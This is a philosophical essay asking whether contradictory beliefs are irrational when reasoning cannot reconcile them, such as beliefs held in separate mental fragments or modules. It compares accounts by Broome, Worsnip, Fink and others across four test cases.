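# Is incoherence among beliefs irrational when reasoning cannot remove it?

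## Incoherent beliefs, divided minds and four test cases

Contradictory beliefs are the standard example of irrational belief. Someone who believes that the library opens on Sundays and also that it does not has made a mistake, which an observer can point out without knowing the library's hours. Usually the person notices the contradiction after a moment's thought and gives up one of the beliefs.

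Reasoning cannot remove some conflicts between beliefs. Two conflicting beliefs may sit in parts of the mind that exchange no information, and an engineer could in principle build a machine with the same division. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, disagree about whether an agent, human or artificial, is irrational if no reasoning available to it could ever make the two beliefs coherent. Some think rationality requires coherence among all of an agent's beliefs, even across such divisions. Others think it can require only what the agent's own reasoning could achieve, and there are several other positions.

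### Formal incoherence

In the loosest sense, mental states are incoherent when they clash. In *Coherence*, Worsnip calls a clash formal when it shows in the pattern of the attitudes alone, with letters standing in for their particular contents. The simplest example is believing both p and not-p, which clash whatever sentence replaces p and whatever evidence the believer has. Worsnip contrasts this with a person who believes that the cat has muddy paws and that the cat has not been outside. Those beliefs are also in tension, but only because of what people know about cats and mud. The tension disappears if the cat has been playing in a tub of mud indoors.

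It can take more than two beliefs to produce a formal clash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of a person who believes that they are a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that they have overcooked the eggs. Any two of these beliefs could be true together, but not all three. Such cases matter for divided minds because a person can keep two of the beliefs in one part of the mind and the third in another, and never encounter a contradiction within either part.

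Degrees of belief, or credences, can also clash. Credences range from 0 to 1, and because exactly one of p and not-p is true, the axioms of probability require an agent's credences in the two to add up to 1. If an agent has a credence of 0.6 in p and 0.41 in not-p, they add up to 1.01. This small excess might never affect what the agent does, but the clash is as formal as the others because it arises whatever proposition p is.

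Worsnip notes that some writers call certain combinations of attitudes "incoherent" whether or not they are irrational, while for others, to call a combination incoherent is to call it irrational. Only the first use leaves open whether incoherence in a divided mind is irrational. "Formal incoherence" is therefore best taken as the name of a pattern, and whether that pattern is irrational needs a separate argument.

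### Structural and substantive rationality

Structural rationality means having attitudes that fit together, whatever the evidence for each. Substantive rationality means responding correctly to one's reasons or evidence. A believer in astrology can have perfectly coherent beliefs and still be substantively irrational, because the evidence is against astrology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates structural irrationality with Ravi, who believes both that all taxes are illegitimate and that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal will think Ravi has good reasons for the second belief, an anarcho-capitalist will think he has good reasons for the first, and someone with no political views may have no opinion, but all three can agree that the combination is irrational.

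Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord have defended different versions of the view that these are not separate standards, because structural irrationality is just a guarantee of substantive failure. Evidence never sufficiently supports both p and not-p, so anyone who believes both must have misjudged the evidence somewhere. Credences pose a problem for this view. Suppose the evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in p, and correspondingly of 0.4 or 0.39 in not-p. Someone who adopts 0.61 for p and 0.4 for not-p has credences that are each permissible but are incoherent together, since they add up to more than 1. A defender of the view can answer that evidence never permits such a choice.

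If the reduction is right, the fault in a divided mind would lie in whichever belief lacks support. A barrier between the beliefs would matter only if it affected which evidence counts for or against each of them.

Those who do treat coherence as a standard of its own have to say what exactly it demands. Write B for "the agent believes that" and R for "rationality requires that". A narrow-scope requirement against contradictory beliefs then reads:

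B(p) → R(not B(not-p))

If the agent believes p, rationality requires the agent not to believe not-p. A wide-scope requirement puts the whole combination inside the demand:

R(not [B(p) and B(not-p)])

The wide version forbids holding the two beliefs together but leaves open which of them must go. Under the narrow version, if an agent believes p, rationality requires the agent not to believe not-p, even if believing p was foolish. An agent who believes both would face two such demands and have to drop both beliefs. The wide version has neither result. Ali, another of the encyclopedia's characters, believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot fly. Under the wide version, Ali may restore coherence by giving up the belief that he is Superman, but the reason to give up that belief in particular has to come from the evidence.

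A wide-scope requirement may not stay neutral between two clashing beliefs when the agent cannot change one of them. Kieran Setiya has argued that if there is always a reason to satisfy such a requirement, and the agent cannot change one of the clashing attitudes, then there is a reason to change the other, since nothing else would satisfy the requirement. An agent stuck with a bad belief would then have a reason to abandon a good one. The argument assumes that a reason to reach an end is also a reason to take any step necessary for it, which John Broome rejects. Michael Bratman instead replies that the reason to be coherent does not apply where the agent cannot change the attitudes concerned.

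### Fragments and modules

Philosophers have usually represented everything a person believes with a single object, such as one consistent list of propositions or one assignment of credences. This fits Frank Ramsey's image of belief as a map by which we steer. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) argues for replacing the map with an atlas, an image that comes from Seth Yalcin. A person with an atlas steers by different pages in different circumstances.

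Each page is a fragment, a body of belief that guides thought and action in some circumstances and is out of use in others. Egan gives the example of a friend whose television went dark in a power cut. The friend went upstairs to check email instead and flipped the switch on the computer. The friend obviously knew that computers need electricity, but this knowledge was stored without being activated, meaning at work in thought or action at that moment. Two fragments can also be active at once. Egan adapts a case of Robert Stalnaker's in which a player makes expert chess moves while sincerely giving classmates terrible advice about their games.

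Borgoni, Kindermann and Onofri, in *The fragmented mind*, state the general thesis that an agent's overall belief state divides into fragments which, taken together, need not be consistent or include everything the agent's beliefs entail. The same belief may appear in many fragments. How to model fragments precisely is a further problem.

A module is a different kind of division. The term comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who in 1983 listed nine marks of a modular system, including speed, automatic operation and a restricted subject matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) singles out another mark, encapsulation, as more or less essential. A system is encapsulated to the degree that it cannot use information stored elsewhere in the mind. The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines with differently angled arrowheads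 still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Fodor held that the systems behind perception and language are modular but the general reasoning that settles what to believe is not.

A module is a mechanism that turns a certain kind of input into a result, whereas a fragment is a body of beliefs. Both can be encapsulated. Jenkin (2025), in *Encapsulated Failures*, points out that a pocket of belief can be cut off from the rest of the mind without being fast, automatic or specialised. In practice, a module's boundary is firmer. People can often break down the boundary between two fragments by attending to their contents, but no amount of attention lets a belief about the lines change how the lines look. Encapsulation also comes in degrees. The language faculty regularly draws on both sight and hearing, whereas the part of vision that detects edges rarely if ever uses information from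 another sense.

### Four cases

Four cases show how the positions differ. All four contain formal incoherence, which reasoning could repair only in the first. In each of the others, reasoning fails for a different reason.

In the best-known case, from *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis reports that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. "Roughly" meant to within 20 degrees. The three beliefs cannot all be true, because even if the street and the railway each leaned 20 degrees towards the other, their directions would still differ by 50 degrees.

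Lewis attributed the belief about the street to one fragment, the belief about the railway to another, and the belief that the two were parallel to both. Egan describes how Lewis would then have behaved. Asked for north while walking on Nassau Street, he would have pointed across the street. On the train, he would have pointed along the tracks. In either place he would have said that the other route ran parallel. A person with a single, geometrically impossible map of Princeton would not act like that, and it may not even be clear how such a person would act. Lewis behaved like someone who had two geometrically possible maps and used them in turn.

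Lewis told the story to make a point about logic. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, yet Lewis plainly did not believe everything. He argued that no fragment of his beliefs contained or implied the conjunction of all three, so he never had the contradiction as a premise.

Lewis's beliefs changed as soon as the fragments came together. He concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest, which meant keeping the belief that they were parallel and giving up the other two. He already had the reasoning ability this required and lacked only an occasion to think of the three beliefs together. The change also depended partly on his evidence. Jenkin imagines a Lewis who changes the directions on a whim and arrives at northeast–southwest by luck. This Lewis has coherent beliefs but has neglected the evidence of remembered walks and landmarks,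 so he is still open to substantive criticism, though no longer to structural criticism.

The second case is a straight stick standing half in water, which looks bent even to a viewer who knows all about refraction. This alone is not formal incoherence, because an experience is not a belief, a point Worsnip makes with a spoon in a glass of water. To be incoherent, the viewer must also believe that the stick is bent. According to Jenkin, who uses a pencil, every glance produces an automatic, perhaps fleeting, belief that the pencil is bent, and a person reaching for it will find it hard not to grab where a bent pencil would be. Quilty-Dunn, in *Believing in Perceiving*, defends beliefs of this kind, which form without any check against background knowledge and last as long as the person keeps looking. The person endorses only the contrary belief, and so will say, if asked, that the stick is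 straight. Other philosophers hold that what persists is a mere seeming. Whether it counts as a belief is a separate dispute, but the stick tests the rationality of incoherence only if it does.

Here the viewer has already reasoned correctly to the right conclusion, but that conclusion has no effect on the process that turns the look of the stick into a belief, so the next glance renews the false belief. Shutting one's eyes would remove it, but that is not reasoning. The case also illustrates Setiya's argument, since the only one of the two beliefs the viewer could give up while still looking is the true one.

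In the third case, a mathematician accepts a set of axioms and also believes a conjecture because it has held in every instance examined so far. Nobody knows that the axioms refute the conjecture, and the shortest proof that they do is a trillion lines long. Reading one line a second without sleep, the mathematician would need more than 31,000 years to read it. The incoherence is formal because it lies in the contents of the beliefs alone, though no human could see it there. This is an extreme version of a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Broome, who asked whether people are irrational if their beliefs are inconsistent in a way that only a complex proof would reveal.

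No barrier separates the mathematician's beliefs, which can all be in a single fragment and active at the same moment. The mathematician lacks the time and memory to check the proof. This limit depends on the reasoner, because a computer that checked a billion lines a second would finish in about 17 minutes, and a test for the computer would need a longer proof. Jenkin counts limits on memory and attention as part of the mind's architecture, along with the barriers between its parts. If that is right, one cannot distinguish the long proof from the other cases merely by saying that only they involve the structure of the mind.

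The fourth agent is imaginary and has two stores of belief that it can never consult together. One contains p and guides the agent on some occasions, the other contains not-p and guides it on the rest, and each is internally consistent. Even if the agent reasons flawlessly from either store, it will find nothing to correct, because it never reasons from both beliefs at once. Unlike Lewis's fragments, which were separate only until he thought about them, these stores stay separate by design. The design must also rule out indirect routes, since the agent could discover the conflict by writing down "p" while using one store and reading the note while using the other. This agent also differs from the viewer of the stick, who knows about the conflict but cannot end it.

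A separation this complete also raises a doubt about whether there is only one agent. Egan mentions science-fictional cases in which it seems right to say that one agent is present by day and another by night, and thinks it hard to say where the boundary lies. If the two stores belong to two agents, each agent is coherent and neither believes both p and not-p.

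## The view that coherence is required of the whole agent

According to the whole-agent requirement, rationality demands coherence among all of an agent's beliefs, including beliefs in different fragments. The imaginary agent believes p in one store and not-p in the other. One of these beliefs must be false, despite the barrier between the stores. On this view, the agent is irrational because it believes both, whether or not it could ever repair the fault.

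The whole-agent view fits the way people usually judge coherence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an observer can make these judgements without knowing anything about the agent's situation. Suppose someone intends to go to medical school, believes that this requires taking the entrance exam, and does not intend to take it. The observer can tell that something is wrong without asking about the person's grades or savings. A defender of the view would add that the observer doesn't need to know how the person's memory is organised either.

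If barriers between beliefs excused incoherence, some people would also be excused too easily. Worsnip's *What is (in)coherence?* describes Fabian, who believes that most women find him extremely attractive. Fabian knows of research showing that men like him overestimate their appeal, and the women he approaches often ask him to leave them alone. When he thinks about this, he admits that his evidence is poor. Then he gets into his sports car, turns up the stereo, soon stops thinking about it, and keeps the belief. If keeping these thoughts apart were enough to make him rational, he would become more rational each time he did this. But the example shows only that some barriers don't excuse incoherence, because Fabian maintains his own barrier and could stop, whereas the agent with two stores did not build its barrier and cannot remove it.

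Egan lists how to evaluate fragmented believers among the problems that research on fragmentation has yet to solve. Borgoni (2021) addresses the same subject in *Rationality in Fragmented Belief Systems*. Much of the case for norms that apply across fragments comes from philosophers writing about rationality in general.

### Broome's strict requirements

In *Rationality*, Broome distinguishes two senses of "rationality". It can be a property that people have to a greater or lesser degree, or a source of requirements, as the law and convention are. Just as the law requires people not to defraud each other, rationality requires them not to believe both a proposition and its negation. A person is fully rational if they satisfy every requirement of rationality that applies to them. Anyone who falls short of this is somewhere on a rough scale. A person becomes more rational if they satisfy one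 more requirement while still satisfying all the ones they did before, and some requirements matter more than others. Only someone low enough on the scale counts as irrational, and Broome leaves "low enough" vague.

The requirement against contradictory beliefs is strict, with no exception for people who cannot notice or correct the contradiction. A person might drink so much whisky that they believe both p and not-p and cannot resolve the contradiction. By Broome's definition, they are not fully rational until they lose one of the beliefs, even if they can do nothing to sober up sooner.

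For Broome, reasoning is one way to meet the requirements of rationality, but it does not determine what they are. When someone who believes that it is raining looks up from work and sees that the rain has stopped, unconscious processes remove the old belief without any reasoning. When those processes fail, people can try to meet the requirements themselves by reasoning. Broome's later book, *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), is largely about how far reasoning can bring people to satisfy the requirements. That would hardly be an open question if a requirement stopped applying wherever reasoning could not satisfy it.

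Broome offers two general principles for working out what rationality requires. The first is that rationality depends only on the mind, so a hotel guest who has no idea that the building is on fire is not irrational for staying in the room. This principle does not settle the dispute about divided minds, because a barrier between two fragments is itself a feature of the mind, and an opponent can say it matters. The second principle, that rationality requires coherence within the mind, gives the whole-agent requirement more support, since a fragment is only part of a mind. Beyond these principles Broome relies largely on intuition, so someone who finds it intuitive that the agent with two stores has done nothing wrong has little reason here to change their view.

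Broome also does not think that rationality forbids every inconsistency. Any modest person believes that some of their beliefs are false, which is inconsistent with their other beliefs (the preface paradox is a version of this). Forbidding this would be "implausibly demanding". On his view, rationality still forbids believing both a proposition and its negation. That rule applies to the agent with two stores, and to the person looking at the stick if the stick's appearance really produces a belief.

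Lewis's case is less direct because no two of his three beliefs contradict each other, but another of Broome's requirements applies to him. If someone believes p, believes that if p then q, and cares whether q, rationality requires them to believe q. Lewis believed that Nassau Street ran east–west and that the railway was parallel to it. If he accepted the obvious geometry and cared which way the railway ran, rationality required him to believe that it did not run north–south, but he already believed that it did. He therefore had to break either this requirement or the one against contradictory beliefs until he changed his mind about the street or the railway.

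The mathematician probably avoids the charge of irrationality. Most of the trillion lines between the axioms and the refutation are propositions whose truth the mathematician has never wondered about. Nothing requires the mathematician to believe them, so no chain of requirements leads to a contradiction.

### Davidson on divided minds

The philosopher Donald Davidson also connected coherence with the whole agent, arguing that nothing could have a mind unless it were rational on a large scale.

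In Worsnip's version of the argument, a man called Tim intends to drink a beer and walks to the fridge. An observer concludes that Tim believes there is beer in the fridge. This assumes that Tim's beliefs, intentions and actions fit together. Without that assumption, the observer could equally suppose that Tim believes the fridge is empty and the only beer is in the garage. The observer does not have to assume that Tim is being sensible. Tim may be relying on a vague memory of buying beer that his brother has since drunk, and he may be due at a child support hearing. Worsnip concludes that to interpret people we must assume that they are broadly coherent, but not that they respond well to their reasons, and thinks that Davidson's own claim was mainly about coherence too.

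It may then seem puzzling that anyone can hold contradictory beliefs. Davidson answered that the puzzle arises from the mistaken assumption that all of a person's beliefs, desires and principles are present and at work at once. If a mind has parts, two contradictory beliefs can each guide the person without interacting. But Davidson divided the mind to explain how a person can be irrational, and if the division also made the person rational, there would be no irrationality to explain.

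The argument requires coherence only on a large scale. An observer can make sense of Tim even if a few of his beliefs clash, so the argument does not show that each clash is a fault. It does explain why the standard of coherence applies to people and not to stones, because a person has beliefs only by being mostly coherent, and so can fall short of a standard that they generally meet.

Davidson's argument also bears on whether the agent with two stores is one agent. An observer could interpret the agent's behaviour as that of one mind with a local fault if the stores disagreed about p but agreed about almost everything else. If they disagreed about almost everything, the observer would make better sense of the behaviour by supposing there were two agents, neither of them incoherent. The whole-agent requirement is therefore best supported where fragments overlap a good deal, as Lewis's did.

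### Incoherence as a disposition to revise

Broome lists requirements of coherence without claiming to say what they have in common. Worsnip tries to identify a common feature by defining incoherence. On this definition, attitudes are incoherent if and only if it is part of what it is to have them that any agent with all of them is disposed to give up at least one when conditions are fully transparent. Conditions are fully transparent when the agent knows and consciously believes that they have the attitudes, without self-deception, fragmentation or any other failure of self-knowledge about them.

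One of Worsnip's examples is a woman who intends to tell a friend that the friend's partner is cheating. She believes that she can do so only by calling today. If she never considers the intention and the belief together, she may not get round to calling. But suppose she announces that she definitely intends to tell her friend, that calling today is the only way, and that she has no intention of calling. It would sound like a joke. If she meant it, people would doubt that she really intended, rather than merely wished, to tell her friend.

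The definition concerns what agents would do under full transparency, even if they are never in that condition. Clashing attitudes are therefore incoherent even when fragmentation keeps the agent from noticing the clash. Lewis, for example, gave up two of his three beliefs once he thought of all three together, so the three were already incoherent.

The viewer of the stick is harder to classify. The viewer may know that the look of the stick produces a belief that it is bent, and that this belief contradicts what they know about refraction, yet still have the belief. When an attitude survives this kind of awareness, Worsnip generally responds that it was something weaker than a belief, which would remove the incoherence from this case. A defender could instead count the barrier around vision as a kind of fragmentation. The viewer would then not be in conditions of full transparency, however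 much they knew about their own mind.

By contrast, the mathematician's beliefs are not incoherent on this view, because full transparency means knowing which attitudes one has, but not what follows from them. A mathematician could be fully aware of believing both the axioms and the conjecture and feel no pressure to give up either. Worsnip accepts such results in principle, since the paper leaves open whether coherence requires logical consistency.

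Full transparency is impossible for the agent with two stores, and it is not obvious that something can be disposed to do what it will never be in a position to do. A glass is still fragile in packaging that guarantees it never breaks, but the packaging is not part of the glass, whereas the barrier is part of the agent. Still, if evidence for not-p entered the store that contains p, the agent would have to weigh the two and would give one up. It would do the same if evidence for p entered the store that contains not-p. This is a good reason to say that the disposition exists and the barrier only prevents it from operating. If so, Worsnip's definition can count a clash as incoherent even when the agent's reasoning cannot reach it. On Worsnip's account, anyone who denied that the disposition exists would also have to deny that both states are beliefs.

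Julian Fink points out a problem with Worsnip's definition. A person who wants to go skiing, but has no belief about whether they want to, need not be irrational. Yet if they became fully aware of the desire, they would come to believe that they had it, so having the desire without that belief counts as incoherent under the definition. The example shows that making an agent fully aware can change the mental state being assessed, and in a divided mind it would remove the division.

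The other objection is that the definition gets the explanation backwards. Fullhart and Martinez (2023), in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*, note that people who discover contradictory beliefs see that something has to go and then reason about which, rather than just finding one of them gone. They revise because they recognise the incoherence, so the incoherence cannot consist in the tendency to revise. Worsnip's later work claims more modestly that this tendency is a test for incoherence. But the test does not settle what is wrong with two beliefs that no one will ever consider together.

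### Incoherence as guaranteed failure

Fullhart and Martinez look for the fault in how the attitudes relate to the world. A belief is satisfied if it is true, and an intention is satisfied if the agent carries it out. A set of attitudes is coherent if there is a logically possible world in which all of them are satisfied and the agent still has exactly the attitudes described and lacks those described as missing. The condition on missing attitudes covers people who fail to intend the necessary means to their ends. Suppose someone intends to officiate at a friend's wedding and believes that this requires intending now to get ordained, but doesn't intend to get ordained. If the belief were true and they carried out their intention to officiate, they would have to intend to get ordained, and so would no longer fit the description.

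On this account, an agent can be incoherent whether or not they can notice or change it. No possible world makes both p and not-p true, so the agent with two stores is incoherent however separate the stores are. If a credence should match the probability of a proposition given the evidence, then credences of 0.7 in p and 0.4 in not-p also cannot both match, even if they are stored in different fragments, because the two probabilities add up to 1.

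The account is less demanding about what an agent fails to believe. Someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, can be coherent without believing q, because p and q might both be true while the person has no opinion about q. Fullhart and Martinez count this gap as incoherent only if the person cares whether q. Understood this way, the whole-agent requirement allows one fragment of the mind to lack useful information stored in another.

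Fink (2023), in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, starts from a similar idea, that attitudes are structurally irrational when they cannot all succeed together. Fink adds three conditions. A contradiction must follow by logic alone from the attitudes and what they need in order to succeed. The person must be able to infer it. And they must not have a justified belief that the inference is invalid or that the contradiction is true. This last condition is meant to exempt the few philosophers who have worked out a serious case that some contradictions are true.

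The logical condition excuses someone who believes that Batman is a hero and that Bruce Wayne is not. The two beliefs cannot both be true, because Batman is Bruce Wayne, but someone who does not know this cannot discover the conflict by logic. Lewis's beliefs also yield a contradiction only when combined with some geometry, though he presumably believed the geometry too.

The three accounts give different results for the four cases, assuming that the look of the stick produces a belief.

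| Case | Worsnip | Fullhart and Martinez | Fink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's beliefs about Princeton | Incoherent | Incoherent | Irrational |
| The stick in water | Incoherent if the barrier around vision counts as fragmentation | Incoherent | Irrational |
| The trillion-line proof | Not incoherent | Incoherent | Not irrational for a human |
| The agent with two stores | Incoherent if the blocked disposition still exists | Incoherent | Irrational if it could infer the contradiction once given both beliefs |

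Fink treats the cases of the long proof and the two stores according to whether the person can infer a contradiction. A person can do this if they would find the contradiction after someone made them aware of the attitudes and they used all of their logical ability. The mathematician would fail even then. Fink compares a case in which the axioms of arithmetic contradict Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, without anyone knowing. Fink argues that an account of irrationality should not condemn combinations of beliefs that no actual person could identify as faulty. A computer fast enough to check the proof's trillion lines would be irrational if it held the mathematician's beliefs.

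The agent with two stores easily passes the test if it has any grasp of logic, because it could see the contradiction if shown p and not-p together. It does not matter that the agent can never put them together itself. Fink does not require conscious access, partly so that unconscious prejudices can count as structurally irrational.

The test is in tension with Fink's reason for adding the conditions, which is that it is unfair to charge people with irrationality if they are genuinely unable to detect that their attitudes cannot succeed. The agent with two stores cannot detect this, but the test ignores that inability by supplying the beliefs from outside. It does not supply the mathematician with extra time or memory. Fink could reply that rationality concerns what an agent does with its beliefs, so logical ability matters and access does not. But if barriers and limits on memory both belong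 to the mind's architecture, as Jenkin thinks, an agent cannot reason its way past either. Fullhart and Martinez avoid the problem by excusing neither agent, but they must then count the mathematician as incoherent.

### The objection that the standard is too demanding

Many people will find this consequence too hard to accept. Zewdie observes in *Broomean Rationality* that ideal requirements are designed to leave out the limits of those they apply to. For example, people need time to update their beliefs, so someone who sees that the rain has stopped may briefly believe both that it has stopped and that it is still raining. A strict requirement applies even during that moment, but if "ought" implies "can", it is hard to see how anyone ought to do better.

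Defenders can reply that measuring an agent against a standard need not involve blaming it. A watch that loses a minute a day is inaccurate, even if no watchmaker of its time could have built a better one. We can call it inaccurate, and call another watch closer to perfect, without criticising the watch or its maker. Similarly, the person looking up at the sky is very slightly less than fully rational for a moment, but nobody need reproach them for it. Personal criticism depends on what the person could have noticed or done, and Fabian is open to it in a way that the agent with two stores is not.

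Broome's scale allows a person to break a requirement without being irrational overall. Broome discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes that he ought to hand over Jim, an escaped slave, but does not intend to. Huck breaks the requirement to intend what he believes he ought to do. But the intention might conflict with many of his other deeply held moral beliefs, and then he would be more rational overall without it. An agent whose beliefs are orderly except for one isolated contradiction could also rank high on the scale.

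The reply makes the whole-agent requirement easier to accept, but also weaker. "Less than fully rational" is a milder charge than "irrational", and an opponent who cares only about whether the agent can be criticized could agree with it. Some disagreement remains, because on Broome's scale the agent with two stores would become more rational if it lost one of its contradictory beliefs and nothing else about its rationality changed. Someone who thinks unreachable clashes do not count at all would have to deny this.

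It is less clear why anyone should care about that improvement. Broome leaves open whether people have any reason to satisfy the requirements of rationality, and Worsnip takes no firm stand. The agent might also become more coherent by losing the belief that its evidence supported and keeping the false one, in which case it would know less about the world.

Daoust (2026), in *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements*, suggests that it may be a mistake to look for the value of coherence on its own. Requirements of coherence may have no normative significance in isolation, but they can still be attractive as parts of larger theories of rationality, justification and response to evidence, in which coherence plays an important role alongside other standards. Daoust calls this a "nonseparable" defence of coherence.

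This makes the point of the whole-agent requirement clearer in the case of the agent with two stores. If one store contains the evidence for p and the other the evidence against it, each belief may be a good response to the evidence in its own store, but neither is a response to all the agent's evidence. The contradiction is a sign of this wider failure, and deleting a belief at random would remove the contradiction without correcting the failure. To correct it, the agent would have to weigh the two bodies of evidence together, which the barrier prevents.

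## The view that only incoherence reasoning can remove is irrational

The barrier between the two stores prevents the agent from ever weighing its evidence for p against its evidence for not-p. On the remediability view, an agent in this position is not irrational, however badly its beliefs fit together. As a principle, the view reads:

> An incoherent set of attitudes is irrational for an agent at a time only if reasoning available to the agent at that time could end in a coherent set.

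The view seems to have no standard statement. Its parts come from separate debates. Some philosophers argue that "ought" implies "can", others that rationality governs reasoning rather than the states it produces, and others that calling people irrational criticizes them personally. None of these claims implies the view without further premises.

The principle is compatible with the agent's beliefs clashing. It also doesn't apply to substantive rationality, so an agent can still be criticized for believing p without evidence.

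On this view, "a coherent set" has to mean the particular attitudes that clash, not everything the agent believes. Nobody could reason their way to complete coherence, so on the wider reading nobody would ever be irrational. The reasoning must also remove the clash because it is a clash. The mathematician could decide that a run of favourable instances is too little evidence for a conjecture, and suspend judgement. The remaining beliefs might then be coherent, but the mathematician would not know that the earlier ones had clashed. If being unable to find a clash is an excuse, it should still be one when the agent could remove the clash by luck.

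### Three meanings of "cannot"

To remove incoherence by reasoning, an agent has to bring the beliefs together, work out that they conflict, and give up at least one of them. Reasoning can fail at any of these stages. The agent with two stores fails at the first because it has no way to bring its beliefs together. The mathematician fails at the second because the proof that the beliefs conflict is a trillion lines long. The viewer of the stick fails at the third, having reasoned to the right answer but still believing that the stick is bent.

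| Case | If only a missing route excuses | If only an overlong route excuses | If only a belief that survives reasoning excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis's beliefs about Princeton | Not excused | Not excused | Not excused |
| The stick in water | Not excused | Not excused | Excused |
| The trillion-line proof | Not excused | Excused | Not excused |
| The agent with two stores | Excused | Not excused | Not excused |

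The principle as worded covers all three kinds of failure, since each prevents reasoning from ending in a coherent set. Anyone who wants a narrower excuse has to explain why one kind of failure matters more than another. Fink's account, for example, excuses the mathematician but not the agent with two stores. There is some reason to do the reverse, since enough computing speed would solve the mathematician's problem but would not help the agent with two stores.

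The viewer of the stick is the hardest of the three to classify. The viewer has reasoned as well as anyone could, so there seems to be nothing to criticize. But the viewer also knows about the contradiction, and people usually think it worse to keep a contradiction knowingly than to overlook one. One could even say a route is missing here too, since information passes from vision to reasoning but not back.

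Lewis has no excuse on any of these readings, because he could think of all three beliefs and eventually did. But when he was on the train one afternoon with nothing to remind him of Nassau Street, it is less clear that the reasoning was available to him "at that time".

### "Ought" implies "can"

According to a familiar principle in ethics, people ought to do only what they can do. In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) defends a version on which agents are obligated to do only what they have both the ability and the opportunity to do. Vranas argues that obligations correspond to reasons for action, reasons for action to potential actions, and potential actions to ability plus opportunity. A strong swimmer a hundred miles from the sea has the ability to rescue someone drowning there, but not the opportunity.

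Believing something is not an action in the ordinary sense, so this argument, as it stands, does not apply to belief. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, discuss a version on which an agent ought to do something in certain circumstances only if doing it is feasible for the agent in those circumstances.

Lee (2020), in *The Real Myth of Coherence*, cites two other philosophers who apply the idea directly to rationality. Ralph Wedgwood argues that rationality requires something of people only when they have the specific ability to do it, meaning both the relevant rational capacity and an opportunity to exercise it. Kieran Setiya compares irrationality with moral guilt. On Setiya's view, irrational people have failed to avoid something that others could legitimately expect them to avoid, and what others can expect depends on what those people are capable of.

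Wedgwood's distinction between capacity and opportunity separates two of the cases. The agent with two stores has the capacity to spot a contradiction but never the opportunity, while the mathematician can access both beliefs but lacks the capacity to check the proof. The viewer of the stick has used the capacity to reason, and whether the viewer is "able" to comply depends on whether compliance requires the ability to reason correctly or the ability to get rid of the false belief.

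However, the principle that "ought" implies "can" is not limited to what an agent can do by reasoning. The viewer can get rid of the false belief by shutting their eyes, and someone with a drug that erased selected memories could use it to end a contradiction. If these count as things the agent can do, the agent cannot use "ought" implies "can" as an excuse. The remediability principle needs the extra premise that the relevant ability is an ability to reason, which Wedgwood adds by bringing in rational capacities. This premise is plausible, since swallowing a pill is not a way of thinking better.

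The principle that "ought implies can" is disputed. Buckwalter, in *Ability, Responsibility, and Global Justice*, reviews experiments in which people ascribed moral obligations to agents who could not fulfil them, and concludes that people reject the principle in ordinary moral thinking. The experiments concern moral obligations, so they are only indirect evidence about whether the principle holds for belief. Still, they make it harder to treat the principle as common sense that needs no defence.

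A defender can answer that people use "ought" to describe an ideal, to decide what to do, and to assign blame. An obligation that nobody can meet makes sense as an ideal but is useless to someone deciding what to do. Broome's strict requirements could therefore be correct about the ideal while the remediability principle is correct about advice and blame. The two sides would then disagree only about which of these uses "irrational" belongs to.

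### Requirements on reasoning

The history of the word "rational" gives some support to the idea that rationality is tied to reasoning. According to *Reasons and rationality*, "rational" in one long-standing sense meant "having the faculty of reason", and "rationality", which appeared in 1627, was the name of that faculty. The noun has since come to cover states of mind as well, roughly those that could have arisen from the exercise of reason. This usage concerns whether reasoning could have produced a state, whereas the remediability view concerns whether reasoning could repair it. The answers can differ, as with the agent with two stores, whose beliefs could each have come from excellent reasoning within a single store, though no further reasoning can reconcile them.

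The philosopher Niko Kolodny argued in *Why Be Rational?* (2005) that the requirements of rationality govern processes, such as forming, dropping or keeping a belief, rather than states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two of his arguments. One is that a requirement can guide a person's response only if it governs a process. The other is that requirements on states are redundant once all the plausible requirements on processes are in place.

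Wishful thinking shows why some requirements have to be of this kind. Suppose someone believes it will be sunny tomorrow because they want it to be. The fault is in believing it for that reason. There may be nothing wrong with the wish or the belief, with having both, or with having had the wish first. Many philosophers who accept requirements on states also accept a requirement against wishful thinking.

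If all requirements were like this, the agent with two stores would seem to break none of them. It reasons correctly from p when using one store and correctly from not-p when using the other, so the contradiction is between the two stretches of reasoning, not within either one.

But keeping a belief is also a process on Kolodny's list. If rationality forbids people to keep believing p while they believe not-p, the agent with two stores constantly violates this requirement, which then amounts to the whole-agent requirement. To avoid this result, a defender must say that requirements on processes apply only to beliefs that the agent can use together. That is very close to the remediability principle itself, so the appeal to processes gives the principle less independent support than it first appears to. Kolodny's critics also reject the claim about guidance, pointing out that reasons for belief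 are reasons to be in a certain state and that people are guided by them.

In later work, Kolodny (2007) argues that the choice between narrow and wide scope matters much less for states than for processes, because some requirements on processes are narrow. For states, Kolodny thinks the choice affects only whether someone satisfies a requirement or merely avoids violating it. For example, a narrow requirement that applies only to people who believe p does not apply to someone who lacks that belief, so that person does not violate it. A wide requirement not to combine belief in p with a certain other belief does apply to that person, who satisfies it.

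The encyclopedia's example of Darren shows a problem with narrow requirements. Darren believes that his evidence supports the earth being flat. Under a narrow requirement, he would have to believe that it is flat. If there were always a reason to do what rationality requires, Darren could give himself a reason for this belief merely by misjudging his evidence. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Kolodny concludes that requirements on processes would lead to bootstrapping if people had reasons to conform to them. Someone who bases the remediability view on such requirements therefore has to explain why anyone should follow them.

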